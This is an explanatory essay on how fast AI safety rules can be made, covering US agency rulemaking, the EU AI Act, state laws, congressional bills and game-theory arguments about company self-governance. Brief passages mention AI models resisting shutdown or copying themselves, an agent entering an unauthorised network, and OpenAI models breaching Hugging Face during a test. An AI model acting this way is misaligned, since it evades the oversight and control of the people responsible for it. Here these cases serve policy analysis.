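# Regulation, self-governance and flexible rules for fast AI safety decisions

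## Which AI safety decisions have to be made quickly?

AI governance is the mix of laws, agency rules, company policies and informal agreements that shapes how people build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the frontier developers that make them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, and increasingly lets it run as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself. At any of these stages, someone may have to decide whether to stop the training, repeat the tests, hold the release or switch off the agents for safety reasons.

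Frontier AI models change within months, while laws take years to make and revise. Developers can act within hours, but they compete with one another and answer mainly to themselves. Most proposals for governing frontier AI try to address both problems. Many decisions are not urgent, so knowing which ones are helps in judging these proposals.

### Two clocks

Speed means two things here. Response time is the time between the first sign of a danger and an action that limits it. Rule-change time is the time between someone noticing that a rule is wrong or missing and a new rule taking effect. A fire brigade and a building code serve the same purpose, but people don't expect the code to be revised as quickly as the brigade responds to a fire.

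A rule that lets officials act quickly can still take a long time to adopt. In a report of November 16, 2026, the administration of California's governor proposed that state officials be able to order an immediate halt to a dangerous model, with the order in force while a court reviews it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would allow a response within hours, but the recommendations aren't binding until the legislature passes them.

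The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is closer to the reverse case. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The signatories could presumably rewrite it in a week. It is much less clear who would act if one of them broke it. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a libertarian critique, says nobody has specified which agency judges whether companies keep such commitments, or what would count as failing.

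Response time also depends on who sees the first sign, and that is usually the developer. The California report would cut the deadline for telling the state about serious safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Under a 15-day deadline, the state can learn of an incident two weeks after the company does. Outside testers are slower still. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, needs at least one to two weeks to run its standard evaluation on one model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A deeper study of Anthropic's research took four METR researchers 11 weeks, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access still depends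 on company policy.

### From hours to years

The decisions that have to be made within hours are whether to shut down an AI system or halt a training run. They arise when an agent has entered a network it isn't authorised to access, or when a training run is producing behaviour its developers did not intend, and the damage grows with each hour. Today the developer makes this decision alone. California has no power to order a halt, and a federal power to do so has only been proposed. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Its sponsors introduced it after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

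Under California's plan, the developer would still act first, and the state would step in only when the danger is grave and the company cannot or will not act. According to Al Bayan, companies and their cloud providers would have to prepare to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test those procedures to ensure that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The report concedes that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable. A shutdown order would come too late for those models, so the decision that matters is whether to release them.

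Release decisions have to be made within days to weeks. If tests shortly before a launch show that a model can find security holes in widely used software, the developer has to decide whether to delay the launch and whether to warn the people whose software is vulnerable. If the model is already out, the developer has to decide whether to withdraw it. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

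On paper, then, the company has the last word, but the practice looks less clear. By October the administration had a further framework that it had not published. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system for models. Cato Institute adds that the administration imposed export controls on one leading frontier developer earlier in the year with little or no justification, and that a senior official has said it would probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". The federal government can therefore act fast against a developer, but no statute sets out when it may do so, and companies cannot prepare without knowing the conditions.

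Changing a test or a danger threshold takes months. Developers set most thresholds themselves in safety frameworks, which are published documents where each company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Outside bodies such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) design their own tests, which can quickly become outdated. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. On January 29, 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models had reached the limit of what the new set could measure.

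METR published the replacement on November 20 in its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR doesn't need legislative approval or a public comment period, but the update still came six months after the warning. Some of the delay in rule-making is scientific, and legal reform will not remove that part.

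AISI reached the same limit with its cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that AISI had already tested, became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. This improvement came without a new model launch, so a rule that requires tests only at release could miss it.

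The slowest decisions are about who pays when an AI system causes harm and who may build such systems. These decisions belong to legislatures and, where legislatures have not acted, partly to courts. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, points out in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that a court can hold a company liable for ignoring principles that its industry has accepted. He also recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

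The case for deciding slowly is stronger here than anywhere else in the list. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) argues for faster rules, but acknowledges that political thought has long treated stable law as a condition of due process and legal certainty. If a liability rule changed every quarter, a company could not use it to decide what to insure.

Fast decisions, though, depend on slower ones made before an emergency. An official who orders a halt within hours needs a trigger, meaning a test result or event fixed in advance that sets off a required action. Working out what that trigger should be takes months. The official also needs legal authority, which can take years to obtain.

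### Three arrangements

Formal regulation, which lawyers call hard law, consists of laws and agency rules that bind companies. Only the legislature or the agency can change them, through a set procedure. Changing these rules is slow almost by design, but responding under them can be fast if the legislature has already granted an emergency power.

Self-governance means safety rules that a company writes, applies and changes itself, with no outside body able to compel it. It can be quick on both clocks if the company wants it to be. Soft law, which people often equate with self-governance, is a wider category. It is Marchant's term for measures that nobody can directly enforce in court, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards. When Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they were surprised to find that governments had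 set up more of them than any other kind of body. Some soft law is also enforced indirectly. For example, top academic journals refuse stem cell papers from researchers who cannot show that they followed the field's agreed standards.

Flexible rule structures fall between regulation and self-governance. They keep a binding duty fixed but let an authorised body change the details quickly. For instance, a law might require every frontier developer to test for dangerous cyber capabilities but leave the choice of tests to an agency that can revise the list each quarter. Reuel and Undheim favour a similar approach, with mandatory minimum standards that regulators keep revising as knowledge improves. They think soft law can help prepare for such standards but is not sufficient.

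"Flexible" has another meaning in the regulatory literature. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan uses it for regulation that sets an outcome or a principle and lets each firm choose how to meet it. This does not make the rule quicker to change if regulators have set the wrong outcome.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Marchant argued in 2011 that technology was changing too fast for regulators to keep up. This gap between a technology and the rules that govern it is called the pacing problem. Some gap is normal, and regulators may even leave one deliberately. Margan gives two legitimate reasons to wait. Early rules can stifle a technology while it is still taking shape, and many inventions fail before anyone needs a rule for them. The gap becomes a problem when it lasts longer than those reasons justify.

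In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem with waiting as part of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody can foresee the harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is expensive and difficult.

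Regulators had decades between the early and late stages of older technologies, but that interval has shrunk for AI. Tekla Emborg notes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act did not even define general-purpose AI. Emborg thinks either faster oversight or slower technology could close the gap between AI and its regulation. She spends most of her article on faster oversight, which is less controversial, but thinks it is a mistake to dismiss slowing the technology and would like policymakers to explore an emergency brake on development.

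The dilemma seems more manageable if its two problems are treated separately. Little is known early on, so there is reason to keep the details of a rule easy to change. Because entrenchment makes later action harder, there is also reason to create the power to act early, before anyone knows exactly what it will be used for. A flexible rule structure is meant to do both, but the obvious worry is that a legislature hands over a broad power whose use it cannot foresee.

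### How far the systems move while a rule waits

The size of the gap depends on how fast AI systems change, which we can roughly measure by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. If that length doubles every d months, it doubles T/d times in the T months a rule takes to arrive. The rule then applies to systems with time horizons 2^(T/d) times as long as those of the systems that prompted it.

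Estimates of d vary with the period and the tasks. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days (roughly seven months) since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data for about the same period, or four months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Four months is therefore a reasonable working estimate of d, and seven months is a cautious one.

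| Doubling time | Rule takes 6 weeks | Rule takes 10 months | Rule takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (METR, since 2024) | 1.4 times | 11 times | about 300 times |
| 4 months (working figure) | 1.3 times | 5.7 times | 64 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, cyber tasks) | 1.2 times | 4.4 times | 34 times |
| 7 months (METR, whole series) | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | 11 times |

Which estimate is right hardly matters for a rule that takes six weeks, but differences in doubling time compound into large differences in capability over two years. AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months implied that systems would be 8 times further along after two years. Its new estimate three months later implied 34 times, so a legislator who relied on the first figure would have underestimated progress by a factor of four. A rule has to arrive within one doubling time, or about four months, if systems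 are to be no more than twice as far along by then.

Task length does not measure danger. A model that handles tasks 64 times longer is not 64 times more dangerous, and a small gain in the wrong skill could make a model dangerous in some particular way. METR's time horizons come mostly from self-contained software tasks that a computer can score, and METR says its agents do worse on messier work. AISI likewise cautions that its results do not show how models would fare against defended, real-world systems.

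The trend may also overstate what the models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths on real research, and slower growth, than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. The OpenAI figures do look more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. But the share for the longer tasks was 13% in March, so even on these figures it nearly tripled in seven months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a bill.

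The doubling time might also shorten while a rule is being prepared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Mother Jones summarises the finding as progress at very roughly twice the pace of earlier years, mostly because of the models themselves. If that holds, a calculation with a constant d understates the gap. Outsiders cannot check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

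## Why do laws and agency rules arrive late?

Before a safety rule binds a frontier developer, several bodies have to agree to it, usually one after another. In the United States, Congress grants a power, an agency uses it to write a rule, the White House reviews the draft, and courts may overturn the rule. The European Union writes more of the detail into the law itself, but companies then wait for technical standards that tell them how to comply. All of this counts towards the rule-change time. Most of the steps also protect somebody, so cutting them would weaken those protections.

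### A US agency rule, step by step

An agency needs power from a statute before it can bind anyone, so elected legislators decide what to regulate. No federal statute yet gives an agency general authority over the safety of frontier AI models. An agency could try to stretch an older law to cover them, but that became riskier in June 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

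Once an agency has the legal power to make a rule, it decides whether one is needed and what the options are. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes staff gathering information and writing a concept paper for their managers to approve. Officials told GAO that this early work has no set length and is sometimes a major part of the rulemaking process. Economists, lawyers and subject experts then draft the text and analyse its effects, so that the agency knows what costs the rule would impose.

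If the draft is significant, the agency must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules, before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final version. OIRA normally has 90 days to check the draft against the law, the president's priorities and the work of other agencies. Reviews took 50 days on average between 1994 and 2011, according to ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, while Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts a typical review at roughly two and a half months. Reviews changed ten of the 12 drafts that GAO followed through OIRA, including the binding text of four.

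Regulatory commissions that Congress made partly independent of the president, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, used to skip this review. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) now requires them to submit proposed and final rules. Making an AI regulator an independent commission would not avoid the delay while that order stands.

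Public comment comes between the two reviews. The agency publishes its proposal and the legal basis for it, and anyone can respond in writing. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that courts and others credit this step with better rules, fair treatment of the people affected and political accountability. Comments would matter a good deal for AI, because an agency could easily write a test that doesn't measure what the agency thinks it does. A few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, but they can also afford to send the longest comments.

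After OIRA clears the final version of a rule, publication takes another 16.9 days on average, and almost 46 days at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay*. The rule then normally waits at least 30 days before it takes effect. A major rule, generally one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, normally waits at least 60 days to give Congress time to reject it.

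Opponents can still sue once a rule is issued. Courts check that the agency stayed within its powers and gave adequate reasons, and their decision can come years later. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA's limits on mercury from power plants, more than three years after the agency had issued them, because the EPA had not considered costs when deciding to regulate.

### How long it takes

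Estimates of the total time vary. GAO's 2009 study found an average of about four years across 16 rules, with a range from about one year to nearly 14, but its sample was not representative. The advocacy group Public Citizen found an average of about 2.5 years for economically significant rules, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average rose above four years when the agency had issued an advance notice before its proposal, though nobody knows whether the notice slows a rule down or agencies just use it for difficult rules.

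Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes the idea that the system is stuck. It timed 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days, or about 13 months, excluding any litigation. Almost half the rules took less than a year, while 40 took more than five years. Such long delays raise an average but barely move a median. Public Citizen and Cato both measured from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda, so much of the gap between their figures probably comes from comparing Public Citizen's average with Cato's median.

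The range of rulemaking times is more useful than any single figure. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, agencies finished 61 major rules under two new laws on banking and health insurance that the White House badly wanted to put into effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which expects a fight with industry over almost every rule, finished four in the whole decade, which took ten years on average. A frontier AI rule could be slow because it would be new, technical and contested, but a worried president could also hurry it.

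Even the 13-month median is long for frontier AI. On the four-month working estimate, it covers just over three doublings of task length.

Agencies can act faster by skipping the proposal and prior comment if they find "good cause" that the usual process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In a 2026 report, GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 128 that agencies issued without a prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, which take effect first and may change after comment. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 and asked for comments afterwards on nearly all of them. They used this route heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they quickly issued 55 rules in response to the disease.

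One recent AI rule came quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted AI chips through data centres abroad. Commerce already controlled exports of those chips, so it did not have to wait for a new statute, as it would have to for model safety.

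### The EU AI Act

The European Commission starts an EU law by publishing a proposal and an assessment of its likely effects. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each settle a position, then negotiate a common text and vote on it. Either a majority in Parliament or a large group of governments can therefore block the law. Once the law is in force, its duties start on staggered dates so that companies and national authorities have time to prepare. The dates for the AI Act are listed below.

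| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
| December 2022 | Council settles its position | 19 |
| June 2023 | Parliament settles its position | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | 32 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
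| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring | 79 |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI inside regulated products | 87 |

Developers of general-purpose models had a legal duty for a year before the Commission could fine them for breaching it. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

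Lawmakers spent some of the 39 months on a problem that the drafters had not foreseen. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so a program that ranked job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. A model that can do both has no single intended purpose. The company that builds it may not know how customers will use it, and the customers can't inspect or retrain it. In December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT appeared, governments settled on a Council version that extended the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. Parliament instead wrote separate duties for the models themselves.

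In November 2023, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models and argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise puts basic duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and adds more if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties.

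The slow passage of the EU's AI Act also had a benefit. Had the EU finished the Act in 2022, the law would have had no real place for the models that mattered most a year later. The slow procedure gave legislators time to notice this gap and fix it, but only because ChatGPT came out before they had finished. The next unexpected development may well come after the vote.

Technical standards caused the later delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and well documented, for example, but does not specify how accurate or how well documented they must be. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these terms into checkable requirements, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025.

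The committees missed the deadline. They received the request before legislators had agreed on the text, and the final Act had been in force for only nine months when the deadline fell. The committees also work by consensus among national delegations, which gives smaller countries and firms a say but takes time. Some of the questions had no settled engineering answer. For example, experts do not agree on how to measure whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly.

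In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties, largely because the standards were missing. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most high-risk duties were due to start six days later, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

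The EU took 39 months to pass the Act and about eight months to delay part of it. The delay was easier to agree on because it reduced the immediate demands on everyone regulated, and a fixed deadline also helped. The damage is limited for frontier models because the Omnibus kept the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

### State laws

American states have moved faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 in January 2025 and added its main transparency duties in July. The governor signed it in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, just under a year after it was introduced. But Wiener had already introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, California took almost 23 months to put its first frontier AI duty into effect.

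Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it that June, but the governor signed it only in December, after negotiating changes. Developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The Act as a whole takes effect 22 months after its introduction, on January 1, 2027.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the new state laws with a federal draft in early June 2026. By then, Illinois legislators had passed SB 315, which makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with frontier AI safeguards. The audits don't start until 2028, at least 19 months after the legislature voted, which gives developers time to prepare and auditors time to set up.

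All three laws mostly require disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises SB 53 as requiring large developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does not set a safety level that models must meet. The same article quotes a reporter who says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so a federal law modelled on them would meet less industry resistance. The quick timetable probably depended in part on requiring things that the developers could accept.

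A law passed quickly can also be replaced before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then postponed it. In May 2026, before the Act's main duties had begun, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had yet ruled on either of two pending lawsuits, one from Elon Musk's company xAI and one from the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

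### Congress in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier model safety. The most serious attempt began on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up instead. The House Science Committee cleared its share in July, but by mid-September none of those bills had reached the floor, in what Obernolte called "a frustratingly slow process."

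The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan and others on July 23. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. The larger ones would also need risk frameworks and outside audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days after passage for each of three sets of rules, all with public comment, including the minimum requirements for the risk frameworks. That is less than half of Cato's median. The official could raise the size thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Congress would apparently have to act again to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold.

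The main dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. The bill as introduced would bar states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Industry groups want one national standard because they say conflicting definitions and requirements are costly, especially for small firms. Opponents worry that Congress will block the states, which legislate faster, and then fall behind. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, or nine doublings on the same four-month estimate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he criticised a three-year provision of this kind at a panel on December 1.

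After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Trahan outlined a new version on November 19 that would override only weaker state laws and expand independent verification. She had not released the text by the end of the month. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. If Congress passed a similar bill in mid-2027 and Commerce met its deadlines, the minimum requirements would arrive around the end of that year, some 18 months after the first draft.

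The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill described earlier, shows what can go wrong when legislators hurry. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. As written, the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. It was still in committee in late November, and hearings there could in principle catch such a mistake.

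### Amodei on the mismatch of speeds

The best-known argument that this pace is now too slow is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks even the recent government actions are at least a year behind the technology.

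He doesn't claim legislators should have regulated much earlier, though. He grants that governments often have good reason to move slowly, because their powers are grave. He also thinks a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed its target. For example, developers suspected that models might help someone make a biological weapon, but did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws such as SB 53, which would produce evidence for stricter rules later.

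Amodei thinks that evidence now exists, chiefly in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems. He wants outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three), and he wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. He runs Anthropic, which would have to comply, but expensive tests could hurt its smaller rivals more. His stake in the rules is a reason to examine the details of his plan closely, but the dates above are enough to show that Congress is slow.

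### Existing law as a defence of slowness

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives two reasons not to rush. The first is that many laws already apply to AI. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection, product recalls and past court cases on algorithmic discrimination. Much of this law is technology-neutral, meaning it addresses a harm whatever tool caused it. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether a person or a model writes the email. Technology-neutral laws don't need updating when a new model appears, and they contain no computing threshold that can go out of date.

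This seems largely right for everyday harms, so the pacing problem may be smaller than it looks from a list of missing AI statutes. The argument is weaker for the urgent decisions described in the previous section. General law mostly applies after someone has been hurt and can prove it. It rarely gives an official grounds to stop a training run because of an alarming test result, and it usually doesn't require the company to reveal that result. Liability also adds little deterrence once the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Rinehart himself says that existential risks call for federal rules and that detecting them matters more than preventing them, but outsiders can detect little inside a private laboratory that has no duty to report.

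### The value of waiting

Rinehart's other argument borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company that can invest now or later has the right but not the obligation to act, and that right is valuable while the future is unclear. A regulator who waits holds a similar option. Acting now uses it up and may lock in the wrong rule. On this view, a growing gap between technology and law is often a reason for regulators to keep watching.

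Suppose a proposed rule would bring a benefit of 100 if the danger it targets is real and a loss of 40 if it is not, with even odds of each. Waiting a year would reveal the answer, but the delay would mean a loss of 30 if the danger is real. A third option is to adopt the rule now and repeal it after a year if it proves wrong, for a total loss of 10.

| Choice | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Expected value |
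|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule now | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Rule now, with repeal if wrong | 100 | −10 | 45 |

Rinehart is right that waiting is better than a fixed rule, as the first two rows show, because waiting avoids the mistake and loses little. But a rule that legislators can drop is better than either, because it keeps most of the flexibility of waiting and gives protection in the meantime.

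The ranking depends on the probability that the danger is real, p, and just as much on the harm done by delay. Waiting beats the fixed rule only when 40 × (1 − p) is greater than 30 × p, or when p is below about 57%. It beats the repealable rule only when p is below 25%. At even odds, waiting loses to the fixed rule once the harm from a year's delay exceeds 40, and if the danger could do irreversible harm, the figure might be far higher. Amodei and Rinehart could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the policy, because Amodei thinks p is now high.

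The example also assumes that a year of waiting settles the question. If no one learns anything during the year and the legislature then adopts the rule anyway, waiting is worth only 15. How much anyone learns depends partly on whether developers must report incidents and test results, so Rinehart's argument gives some support to laws like SB 53.

The value of the repealable rule depends on whether it would be repealed if it proved wrong. Repeal can be difficult because agencies and companies get used to a rule, and some profit from it. If a wrong rule had a two-thirds chance of surviving and causing the full loss of 40, adopting it would be worth no more than waiting. An automatic expiry date helps. The audit and transparency duties in the Great American AI Act draft would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle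 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But three years may be too long. If a wrong rule causes a loss of 10 for each year it lasts, a three-year rule is worth 35, the same as waiting. The Omnibus and the Colorado rewrite suggest that legislators can retreat from AI rules quite quickly, although neither shows that they retreat only from bad ones.

The least realistic assumption is that a rule takes effect as soon as someone decides on it. Suppose instead that the procedure takes a year, close to Cato's median, and that each year without the rule lowers the payoff by 30 if the danger is real. If a government waits a year for evidence before it starts drafting, it gets its rule after two years, and waiting is worth 20. If it starts drafting now and abandons the draft if the evidence points against the danger, waiting is worth 35, minus the cost of drafting. A slower procedure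 therefore strengthens the case for starting before the evidence is complete.

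## Why is it not enough for AI companies to govern themselves?

Frontier developers have worked under their own safety rules since 2023, before any legislature had finished writing rules for them. There are good reasons to let developers make many decisions themselves. Their staff are usually the first to see a worrying test result, and can rerun the test overnight on the company's own computers. Some of them helped invent the testing methods. If they find that a threshold is set wrong, the company can change it without anyone else's permission.

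*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on "responsible AI" in companies, a field that covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. It found that this work has become more routine and professional, but that the people doing it often lack training and support from their companies. About two thirds of the studies used interviews, so the review is better evidence of how staff see their work than of how safe the products are. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

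### From a test result to a decision

Safety frameworks are sets of if-then rules. For each dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the company sets a threshold and tests each new model against it. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot show that it falls short, the company has to add certain safeguards before release. For the most dangerous capabilities, it may have to add them before training the model further.

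In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. It released the model with the stricter safeguards, which no law required, even though it had not shown that the model crossed the threshold.

Under Anthropic's rules at the time, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the leaders. Google DeepMind also gives the decision to internal review bodies.

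Most of these people are responsible for the company's revenue or work for someone who is. A board can step in, but that is hard to do. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back five days later after almost all the staff threatened to leave. A board that tried to stop a profitable release could face similar pressure, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a test result.

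### Two developers and one release

Good people and a good framework may not be enough if a competitor is about to release a similar model. Suppose developers A and B each have a model with an unresolved safety problem, and each can either hold the release or ship it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A ships | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

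If B holds, A gets 5 by shipping and 3 by holding. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and nothing by holding. A does better by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that ships with the problem unresolved. A gains 2 by shipping if B holds and 1 if B ships, so a fine above 2 makes holding the better choice in both cases. A fine of 1.5 would make each company want to do the opposite of its rival, so one would probably ship while the other held.

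The fine also has to be likely. If outsiders notice only one violation in four, a company expects to pay a quarter of the fine, so the fine has to be above 8. This is one reason outside testing and incident reporting matter even to someone who cares only about penalties.

Reputation and liability can act somewhat like a fine. A company that expects to lose customers or lawsuits after an accident already has a reason to prevent one, though these losses are less certain than a fine.

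Repeated play also helps. Suppose each company holds until the other ships, and then ships in every later round. A company that ships while the other holds gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in each later one, so holding is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one half. Developers who release several models a year might easily meet that condition. But a company may have little reason to care about later rounds if it thinks that whoever automates AI research first will pull permanently ahead. Each company must also be able to see what the other is doing, which is difficult when a rival uses a model only internally.

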